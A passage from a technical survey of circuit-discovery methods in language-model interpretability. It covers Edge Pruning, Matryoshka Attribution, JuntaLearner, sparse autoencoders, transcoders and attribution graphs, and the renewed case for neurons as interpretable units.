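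The random numbers also keep gates from getting stuck at 0. A gate whose stretched value fell below 0 would otherwise have zero gradient and could never reopen, but random draws sometimes put it between 0 and 1, where the loss can still raise it. Cao and colleagues used these gates with a penalty that stayed at zero for the first quarter of training, rose steadily over the next half and then stayed constant. Bhaskar and colleagues print a variant that adds $\log\alpha$ after the division and sets $1/\beta$, not $\beta$, to 2/3. Taken literally, their formula would make the chance of a nonzero gate about 0.97 at $\log\alpha=0$.

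### Edge Pruning step by step

Bhaskar and colleagues applied these gates to the edges of a transformer. For GPT-2 Small, their method, Edge Pruning, takes 3,000 training steps with 32 pairs of prompts each. It works as follows:

1. Run the full model on the corrupted prompts and store the output of every node.
2. Run the model on the clean prompts with the gates in place. Store all earlier outputs separately, because each node now reads its own mixture of them and a single running total no longer exists.
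3. Give each node $j$ a mask $z_j$ of its own, and keep the edge from $j$ to $i$ only to the extent $z_j z_{ji}$.
4. Measure the KL divergence of the resulting output from the full model's and add a term that enforces the target sparsity.
5. Update the gates by gradient descent, raise the target, and repeat.
6. After the last step, round every mask to 0 or 1.

The node masks in step 3 are a practical fix for training's tendency to end at low sparsity with edge masks alone. Closing a node mask removes all of a node's outgoing edges at once. A node mask can't restore an edge that an edge mask has closed.

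The sparsity term in step 4 is a Lagrangian penalty, one whose weights change during training. If $s$ is the current sparsity and $t$ the target, it is

$$\mathcal L_s=\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2.$$

Training adjusts the gates to reduce the total loss and adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to increase it. While the sparsity is below the target, both weights rise, which increases the pressure to close gates. If the sparsity passes the target, $\lambda_1$ falls. Bhaskar and colleagues include the linear term so that the sparsity can overshoot a moving target instead of trailing it by a constant gap. The target rises steadily from zero over the first 2,500 steps, so the masks can remove the least useful edges first and adapt before the harder removals. The paper describes the sparsity term for edges only, though its settings for GPT-2 Small also list a target for nodes of about 0.7.

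To round the masks in step 6, the program averages all the mask values and searches for the threshold at which the share of masks rounded up equals that average. For example, if four masks end at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is 0.5, so two of the four should be rounded up, and any threshold between 0.3 and 0.6 achieves this. The thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. A user who needs a circuit of an exact size can choose the threshold that produces it.

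### Edge Pruning on GPT-2 Small and compiled models

Bhaskar and colleagues tested circuits on different prompts from those used to find them, whereas earlier studies had often used the same prompts for both. On the pronoun task and a single-template version of the indirect-object task, Edge Pruning did about as well as ACDC and EAP at moderate sparsity and slightly better at high sparsity. Its lead was larger on the greater-than task and on the indirect-object task with 30 templates. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that judging edges individually works well enough when a task has one template or only two possible answers.

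They then varied the number of examples on the 30-template task, with all circuits leaving out 96.6% of the edges:

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 400 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | 0.88 | 40,759 s | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.66 | 43 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.22 | 2,931 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

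After more than five hours of computation, ACDC still had a divergence of 0.92, higher than the 0.69 of a circuit that chooses between the two names at random. EAP took only 21 seconds, but its circuits were far worse and did not improve with more data. Edge Pruning's running time barely changes with dataset size because the number of training steps is fixed. It always processes 96,000 examples, which is 480 passes through a dataset of 200 or just under one pass through a dataset of 100,000.

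How far EAP falls behind depends on the measure. The table reports KL divergence, which Edge Pruning minimises and EAP cannot use. The MIB benchmark compares logit differences and gives most weight to large circuits. On its indirect-object task, EAP and uniform gradient sampling, which learns masks as Edge Pruning does, were both at a distance of 0.03 from GPT-2 Small.

On the two compiled models, whose true circuits are known, Edge Pruning recovered every edge and added none. This check is useful but not demanding, since ACDC also separated the edges perfectly on both models when it used zero ablation, as Edge Pruning did here. For the program that reverses a list, Bhaskar and colleagues found it easy to prune too little or too much until they increased the number of steps to 6,000. This mistake would be harder to recognise on a trained model, where nobody knows the right circuit in advance.

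The circuits found by Edge Pruning and ACDC overlapped about equally with the hand-made circuits. Edge Pruning's circuits overlapped slightly more on the indirect-object task and slightly less on the greater-than task.

Rerunning Edge Pruning from a different random start gives a circuit of nearly the same size and faithfulness, but with some different edges. Over 12 starts on each of three tasks, two circuits typically had 50–70% of their combined edges in common. Two circuits of equal size would then share between two thirds and about four fifths of their edges. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that some components may be vital and others redundant. The penalty makes this variation likely, because when either of two edges is enough, it favors removing one but has little effect on which one is removed.

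### Two circuits in CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues also asked whether a large model evaluates Boolean expressions in the same way when it receives an instruction as when it receives three worked examples. They ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B once for each kind of prompt. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 graphics processors. They then tested both circuits, and the edges common to both, on both kinds of prompt:

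| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Comparing accuracies overstates how closely the circuits match the model. The instruction circuit and the full model gave different answers on 10% of prompts, although their accuracies differ by less than 3 points. If every answer was either True or False, the circuit must have been right and the model wrong on about 3.6% of all prompts.

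The two circuits share 653 edges, or 62.7% of the smaller circuit. Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share less than one edge on average, and Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism explains much of the behaviour in both settings. The shared edges' accuracy, well above chance on both kinds of prompt, supports this. However, the random baseline is very easy to beat. Any two circuits for tasks answered with "True" or "False" probably share many edges near the output, and the study did not include a third task to show how many. It is also unclear how much of the difference between the circuits reflects the prompts. The circuits have 35% of their combined edges in common, compared with 50–70% for repeated runs on a single task in GPT-2 Small, but nobody repeated the runs on CodeLlama.

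A small part of the examples circuit suggests how the model may evaluate an expression such as "a or b". Head 16 in layer 8 attends from the operator back to "a". Head 24 in layer 10 attends from "b" back to the operator and reads the earlier head's output through its value input. Together, the two heads have the information needed to combine "a" with "b". The pattern is the same when "a" is itself a long expression in brackets, whose value the model is unlikely to have computed by then. Bhaskar and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the model guesses this value, continues, and checks the guess later.

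### A random budget instead of a penalty

Edge Pruning needs a penalty, two changing weights and a target that must exceed what is possible, and it produces a circuit of one size. In *Matryoshka Attribution* (September 2026), Arora and colleagues do without all of this. Each component has one score $s_i$, initially zero. At every step, the program draws a budget $k$ at random between 1 and the number of components minus 1, and sets the masks to

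$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k),\qquad\text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i\alpha_i=k.$$

The masks always add up to the budget, so the loss needs no term for size. For four components with scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, the masks are:

| Budget | Score 3 | Score 1 | Score −1 | Score −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

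After training, a circuit of size $k$ keeps the $k$ components with the highest scores and completely ablates the rest. The ranking of components is the same for every $k$, so a larger circuit contains every smaller one.

Because the total is fixed, one component can gain only at the expense of others. The gradient for a score works out as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)\,\big(g_i-\bar g\big),$$

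where $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the component's mask and $\bar g$ is a weighted average of these derivatives over all components. A score rises if keeping the component helps more than average. The factor $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$ is largest for masks near one half, so training concentrates on the components close to the cut-off for the current budget. Arora and colleagues also prove a link to integrated gradients. With plain gradient descent, the expected scores after a single step are approximately integrated gradients minus their average, with the middle of the path between the two prompts counting most. Further training can then correct them for interactions.

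Results on MIB's validation data compare the methods on the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which rewards overshoot, and on compactness, which does not. All four rows concern circuits of edges:

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Edge Pruning, one sparsity | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, uniform budgets | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka, mostly small budgets | 6.29 | 0.92 |

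For indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, the version with uniform budgets has a CPR of 10.59, more than ten times the score of a perfect copy of the model. The score is this high because, for the benchmark, Arora and colleagues maximised the logit difference rather than trying to match the model's. The gradient method did slightly better than both versions on compactness. The Matryoshka method is therefore very good at finding edges that promote an answer, but these results give little reason to prefer it for finding a circuit that behaves like the model.

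The scores don't measure Edge Pruning fairly either, because they cover circuits of all sizes and Edge Pruning optimises a circuit for one sparsity. In circuits of nodes, the Matryoshka method led a node version of Edge Pruning by an average of 0.44 in CPR. The lead shrank to 0.21 when Arora and colleagues trained the node version of Edge Pruning separately at many sparsities, which took far more compute. Some scores also depend on the random start. On the harder science questions with Llama-3.1 8B, the main run scored 2.99, but three runs averaged 2.50.

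On the benchmark's node circuits, the Matryoshka method and the weaker gradient methods ranked the attention heads similarly and disagreed mainly about the MLP layers, which may help explain why the methods perform differently.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Ablating one component at a time can be misleading because other components may compensate for the one removed. For example, Wang and colleagues found backup name movers, which take over when the name movers fail. This self-repair also occurs between whole layers. Philosophers of causation discuss the same structure using an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Her rock breaks the bottle, but the bottle would have broken even without her throw, because Billy's rock was on its way.

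Suppose one name mover contributes 3 to the logit difference, and its backup contributes nothing unless the name mover fails, when it contributes 2.5:

| Intervention | Name mover | Backup | Logit difference | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | – |
| Ablate the name mover | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Ablate the backup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ablate the name mover, hold the backup at its clean value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

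Ablated alone, the two heads seem to matter very little. The last two rows offer two ways to discover the name mover's real effect, which are to ablate the heads as a set or to prevent the backup from reacting. Vaidyanathan and colleagues combine both in JuntaLearner (October 2026). They define the effect of a set $M$ on the clean prompt $x$, while holding a set $W$ of later components fixed, as

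$$E(M;W)=Y(x)-Y\big(x\,\big|\,M=M(\tilde x),\;W=W(x)\big),$$

where $Y$ is the logit difference and $\tilde x$ the corrupted prompt. Components in $M$ take their corrupted values, those in $W$ keep their clean values, and all others respond normally. Pinning is the term for what happens to $W$.

GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and thus $2^{144}$ possible sets, so JuntaLearner learns which sets are worth testing. Each head has a trainable score. At every step, the program:

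1. adds random noise to the scores and takes the $k$ heads with the highest totals as the set $M$, repeating this to get several sets;
2. pins a chosen fraction of the heads downstream of each set, picked at random;
3. measures the effect of each set on the same pairs of prompts;
4. raises the scores of heads that belong to sets with large effects.

The set size $k$ shrinks during training. In GPT-2 Small, it goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1. Large sets are likely to include both a head and its backup, and smaller sets then separate the heads that matter from those that were only in the same sets. For the final ranking, the program adds up each head's gradients over the whole run, after limiting the influence of any single step. It does not use the final scores, because the optimiser, Adam, moves every score by about the same amount per step, whether the head's effect is large or small.

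JuntaLearner usually ablates the candidate circuit itself, so it searches for heads that are necessary to the model, whereas Edge Pruning and the Matryoshka method search for parts that are sufficient on their own.

### What scoring whole sets adds

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on attention heads in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using five tasks per model. The table gives faithfulness, kill (the damage from removing the circuit) and net (that damage minus the average damage to other tasks), each averaged over the fifteen model-task combinations. All the scores favour small circuits, and the best possible value is 1.

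| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Patching one head at a time, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Patching one head at a time, by size | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
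| EAP with integrated gradients, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The default version scores only slightly higher than patching one head at a time, provided that single-head patching ranks heads by signed effect, with those that help the right answer at the top. Single-head patching loses 0.07 to 0.09 on each average if it ranks heads by absolute effect instead, far more than it loses by ignoring interactions. The tuned version has a clearer lead, especially on net, but its scores are inflated because they come from the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each combination and each measure.

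Pinning, the more original part of the method, did not help much. The default settings pin no heads in any of the three models. In GPT-2 Small and Llama, pinning all eligible heads lowered all three scores. In Qwen3, it lowered kill and faithfulness but improved net, and the configurations with the highest net on all five tasks used pinning. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several functions, though they have not checked. The shrinking sets helped more, improving all three scores in all three models compared with training on single heads throughout. Pinning may add little because a set that includes both a head and its backup already prevents the repair.

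These results suggest that self-repair is a serious problem for particular heads but a modest one for the average ranking. In the indirect-object circuit, single-head patching ranked the backup heads above the name movers, and pinning reversed that order. Across fifteen combinations, the same distortion barely affects the scores.

JuntaLearner is also faster than patching every head separately in large models. Exact patching takes one run per head and prompt pair, so the number of runs grows with the number of heads, whereas JuntaLearner's depends only on the number of steps, sets and prompts. On its slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes to train, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. In the two smaller models, where exact patching takes seconds to minutes, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower.

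## Neurons and learned features as nodes

Most of the circuits described so far treat each MLP layer as a single node. That node represents 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small and 14,336 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The same layer takes part in nearly everything the model does, so its presence in a circuit shows where a computation happens but not what it does. A graph with one node per MLP layer cannot show which of the 12,288 neurons in the greater-than circuit's four MLP layers raise the probability of later years. Using whole layers as nodes also rules out very little, since even Bhaskar and colleagues' sparse indirect-object circuit kept at least part of every MLP layer.

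A researcher can divide a layer into nodes by using its neurons, or by training a second network to represent the layer's activity in terms of learned features.

### What one neuron writes

An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$m(x)=\sum_k h_k(x)\,w_k.$$

Here $h_k(x)$ is the activation of neuron $k$ after the nonlinearity, a single number, and $w_k$ is the matching column of the layer's second matrix. Each neuron therefore adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, and the input changes only the multiple. GPT-2 also adds a constant vector.

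In GPT-2 the activation comes from one dot product with the input. Llama, Qwen and most other recent models use a gated MLP, in which two dot products are multiplied together:

$$h_k(x)=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_k\cdot x)\,(u_k\cdot x),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z\,\sigma(z).$$

The first factor works as a gate that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and grows for positive ones. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can add or subtract $w_k$. Researchers call these two directions the neuron's poles and often describe each separately.

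### The argument against neurons

Most researchers had given up on neurons as units by 2023. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, trace this to three observations, each of which seemed to rule out a different part of the programme:

1. A single neuron fires on several unrelated inputs, so no short description fits it.
2. The way a model represents a concept appears to change from layer to layer, so neurons in different layers have no coordinates in common.
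3. Many neurons share the work of recalling a fact, so removing or editing the fact would mean changing all of them.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 on the interpretability of neurons. When a human rater at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability, the median neuron got 0 out of 14 points. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

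The usual explanation is superposition. A model with more concepts than neurons can represent each concept as a direction across several neurons and let the directions overlap. Two neurons can represent three concepts if the directions are 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present, the projection of the activations is 1 on its own direction and −1/2 on each of the others, and a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) removes the negative values. When two concepts are present, the projection on each of their directions is only 1/2, so the scheme suits concepts that rarely occur together. If language models do this on a large scale, the neurons in a circuit each mix several concepts, and it makes sense to find the directions before looking for circuits.

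### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for such directions. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+\epsilon(x),$$

where the $v_i$ are fixed unit vectors, the features, and the $f_i(x)$ say how active each one is. The constant $b$ is the same for all inputs, and the error term $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Training minimises the squared length of $\epsilon(x)$ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which leaves most features at zero on any given token.

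Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turned these features into nodes. They trained SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the vector had dimensions, or 32,768. In their graph, a node is one feature or one error term at one token position. To find a circuit, they:

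1. record every node's activation on a clean and a corrupted prompt;
2. estimate the effect of switching each node from its clean to its corrupted value, using integrated gradients with ten steps because the plain gradient underestimated some nodes in early layers;
3. keep the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold;
4. do the same for the edges.

They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural.

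| Sentence structure | Clean prompt | Verb | Corrupted prompt | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | are | "The parent" | is |
| Within a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | like | "The athlete that the manager" | likes |
| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | does | "The athletes that the managers like" | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | have | "The secretary near the cars" | has |

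Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance under mean ablation, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to reach half. These faithfulness scores leave out the earliest layers, because nodes there respond to particular words and the test prompts used different words from the prompts used to find the circuits. Ablating a few features destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons. Crowdworkers also rated features as more interpretable than neurons.

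Marks and colleagues inspected the circuit for sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb by hand. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect where the clause begins and ends, and carry the subject's number across it. To keep the circuit easy to follow, the researchers raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained. The resulting circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it reproduces about a fifth of the behaviour.

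Features were also useful for editing models. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so it mostly learned gender. Its accuracy on balanced data was 61.9%. A person then read the descriptions of the features in its circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession, which raised accuracy to 88.5%. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups defined by gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Ablating neurons instead gave 75.5% overall and 41.5% in the worst group.

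### Error terms and faithfulness

The error terms in Pythia-70M account for 1% to 15% of the activation variance. Marks and colleagues include them as nodes, which keeps the decomposition exact. But an error node contributes 512 numbers that change with every prompt, and nobody knows what they represent, whereas a feature contributes one number times a known vector.

If an SAE had learned nothing and all its features stayed at zero, $\epsilon(x)$ would equal $x-b$. A circuit with no features and one error node per position in each layer would then be the full model. It would have perfect faithfulness and very few nodes, but it would explain nothing. A high faithfulness score for a circuit with error nodes therefore means that the chosen features are sufficient together with the unexplained remainder. To test whether the features are sufficient on their own, a researcher must also ablate the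 errors.

Marks and colleagues tested the effect of removing error nodes. Removing those of the residual stream badly disrupted the model, and no circuit without them could reach the faithfulness that was possible with them. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less harm. Ablating a few features destroyed performance even when every error node was kept, so the error nodes are evidently not sufficient for the task, though the features may still depend on them.

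A small share of the variance can have a large effect on behaviour. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the residual stream at a single layer with the reconstruction from one of the best SAEs of the time usually made predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A feature circuit needs SAEs at several layers at once.

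### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the vector at one point in the model, but the computation between two such points stays hidden. A transcoder replaces the computation. It takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$m(x)=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i+\epsilon(x),\qquad f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+c_i).$$

Each feature reads the residual stream along $e_i$ and writes to it along $d_i$. An ordinary neuron has almost the same form, but a transcoder usually has many more units than the layer it imitates, and its training keeps most of them inactive on any given input.

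*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature has a separate writing vector for its own layer and for every later one. A feature can therefore contribute to many layers without a chain of near-copies in between. Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives what the paper calls a replacement model. The method was applied to an 18-layer language model and, in a companion paper, to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

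The circuit for a single prompt is an attribution graph. To build one, the method runs the original model on the prompt, records all attention weights and the scaling factors of layer normalisation, and then holds them constant. With these frozen, the only nonlinear step left is the ReLU inside each feature. The input to a target feature $t$ is therefore a plain sum over earlier nodes,

$$e_t\cdot x+c_t=\text{constant}+\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

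where $a_s$ is the activation of source $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ says how strongly one unit of it affects $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Each term of the sum is an edge. In *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for the method, the sources are the input tokens, the active features and the error nodes, and the targets are features and output logits.

Error nodes have no incoming edges. If a feature receives 2.0 from another feature, 0.4 from a token and 0.6 from an error node, a fifth of its input cannot be traced back to the prompt. The errors also guarantee that the replacement model's output on this prompt matches the original's, however poor the transcoder is, so this match is not evidence that the graph is correct. Evidence has to come from interventions, in which a researcher changes a feature and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts.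 Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly describes the graphs as only partially revealing the model's steps.

An attribution graph with frozen attention can also show what a head copied from one position to another, but not why the head attended there. In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers. The graph would show the name movers copying "Mary" to the end of the sentence but omit the step that selects Mary over John.

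### Features for queries and keys

Some recent work tries to fill this gap by splitting queries and keys into features as well. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, replaces parts of GPT-2 with separate transcoders for queries, keys, values and MLP layers. For one head, the query at position $t$ and the key at position $s$ become

$$\hat q_t=b^Q+\sum_i a_{t,i}\,u^Q_i,\qquad \hat k_s=b^K+\sum_j a_{s,j}\,u^K_j,$$

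and the attention score is $\hat q_t\cdot\hat k_s/8$, since 8 is the square root of the head's 64 dimensions. Multiplying out gives one term for every pair of a query feature and a key feature, along with some terms from the constants. About 10 to 20 features are active per token on each side, so a single score has between 100 and 400 such pairs. That is manageable for one head and one pair of words, but the number multiplies quickly over a whole prompt.

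Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, give an example of behavior that these pairs explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of their 129 two-choice questions correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user wanted to use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Key-side features that detect harm interacted with query-side features for refusal, which lowered attention to the correct option. Suppressing one of the query-side refusal features brought accuracy back up to 93%. Goel and colleagues present these results as preliminary, but the intervention is strong evidence that the feature contributes to the drop in accuracy.

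A description of a head based on one task may not hold on other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool that attributes a head's attention and output to features across a wide range of text. They conclude that a head's behaviour across this range rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. For instance, one of the inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit suppresses copying in general.

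### Why the coordinates matter

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues revisited the comparison between neurons and features in their paper on the neuron basis. They noticed that earlier work had compared features with the wrong units. Marks and colleagues had used "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, whether or not a nonlinearity came before it. In an MLP layer, their neurons were therefore the coordinates of the layer's output, after the second matrix had mixed the hidden units together.

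The distinction depends on the notion of a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture treats as special. The residual stream does not obviously have one. If every layer applied the same rotation to what it wrote and reversed it when reading, every coordinate would change but the model would compute the same function, apart from details of normalisation. In practice, some coordinates still stand out. A 2023 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimiser, which scales each coordinate separately during training.

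Hidden activations have a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. For example, a ReLU maps $(1,-1)$ to $(1,0)$. If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes $(\sqrt2,0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$. The result depends on the coordinates in which the ReLU is applied, so training can favor aligning meaningful quantities with individual neurons.

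A circuit can look large simply because of where its nodes are measured. If a behavior depends on only one neuron in a layer, with output vector $(0.5,0.5,-0.5,0.5)$, the circuit needs one node when nodes are hidden activations and four when they are output coordinates. Each of those four coordinates also includes contributions from every other neuron in the layer.

### Subject-verb agreement in the neuron basis

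Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For each sentence structure, they used 300 pairs of prompts to score the nodes and another 40 for testing. They kept the nodes with the highest scores, replaced all other nodes of the same kind with their means, and measured the logit difference between the two verb forms. The SAEs for Llama had eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. Error terms could enter a circuit as nodes if they scored highly enough.

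Circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs at similar faithfulness. When scores came from integrated gradients, this removed most of the advantage of features over neurons. RelP, which changes the backward pass, closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. The result held under zero ablation and when scores were computed from the clean prompts alone. Neurons were also competitive with features in both Gemma models, and wider SAEs made no clear difference.

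| | Marks and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Meaning of "neuron" | any coordinate of an activation vector | a hidden unit of an MLP layer |
| Scores | integrated gradients | integrated gradients, then RelP |
| Neurons needed | about 1,500 for half the performance | about 200 for nearly all of it |

The comparison within Llama shows how much each change contributed, and the choice of coordinates made by far the larger difference. Comparing the two neuron counts doesn't show this, because they come from different models.

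The distribution of the scores helps explain why. Hidden activations have more extreme scores than the other representations, so fewer of them are needed to reach the same total. They are also spread across the model's layers, whereas the highest-scoring MLP outputs are concentrated in the last two.

Two hundred neurons out of nearly 460,000 is a small circuit, but it includes only MLP neurons. Every attention head keeps running, so the circuit does not show how information about the subject reaches the verb. The connections are also far more numerous than the nodes. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and pruned the edges among them, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many to read in a diagram.

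Some of the individual neurons can be interpreted. In a 500-node circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", middle-layer neurons respond to whether the subject is plural when the model processes the subject, and late-layer neurons respond at the last word before the verb. One neuron in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. Other neurons have automatic descriptions with no obvious link to grammar. For example, one of the highest-scoring neurons at the subject is described as responding to chemical production processes. Either this description is wrong, or the neuron also does something else.

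### From Dallas to Austin

The study's other main experiment concerns a two-step question: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The companion paper to *Circuit Tracing* had found features for both steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

They attributed the sum of the five highest logits to individual neurons and kept those responsible for at least 0.5% of the total. They excluded 12 neurons that are active on almost every prompt. Of the remaining 257, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The feature study had reported the same groups.

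To test the groups, they multiplied the activations in each by a constant between −4 and 4. All groups except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes fit the labels. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named another state's capital. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

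This is good evidence that the intermediate step exists and that particular neurons contribute to it. It is weaker evidence that the six groups are the natural way to divide the circuit, because the researchers knew the categories in advance and chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons by hand.

In a second case, which relied less on judgement, Arora and colleagues used 10,000 addition problems to search for neurons whose attribution scores depend on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one highly selective neuron for each of the ten digits. Between a problem whose answer ended in that digit and one whose answer did not, the neuron's score differed in the same direction at least 90% of the time.

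### The replies of November 2026

Arora and colleagues' result did not settle the original objections, because a small circuit of neurons can still be hard to interpret. Shone and Dunlap, in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, took up those objections in late 2026, as did the interpretability company Goodfire.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron contributes rather than what makes it fire. They read its output vector with the J-lens, which shows the concepts a vector stands for as a list of tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J-lens as an average of the model's derivatives over many token positions. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. The existing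 automatic description of the neuron does not mention John.

Their answers to the three objections are of unequal strength:

| Objection | Finding | Effect on the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons fire on unrelated inputs | A neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer | Grants the mixed inputs, but disputes that the contribution is mixed |
| Layers do not share coordinates | A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers | Contradicts it for most layers |
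| Many neurons share each fact | Making the model get a fact wrong usually takes many neurons, but most of them stand for related concepts | Grants the spread, but disputes that it makes facts unreadable |

The last finding means that a faithful circuit for a fact will have many nodes, even if each has a sensible label. The first finding depends on the J-lens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that very noisy derivatives at some positions corrupt its average. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried neurons on practical problems. Neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

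Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation. Cammarata and Chris Olah helped popularize the idea with a circuit they found in InceptionV1 in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to be spread across dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron recovers the car from that combination of dog neurons. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one function.

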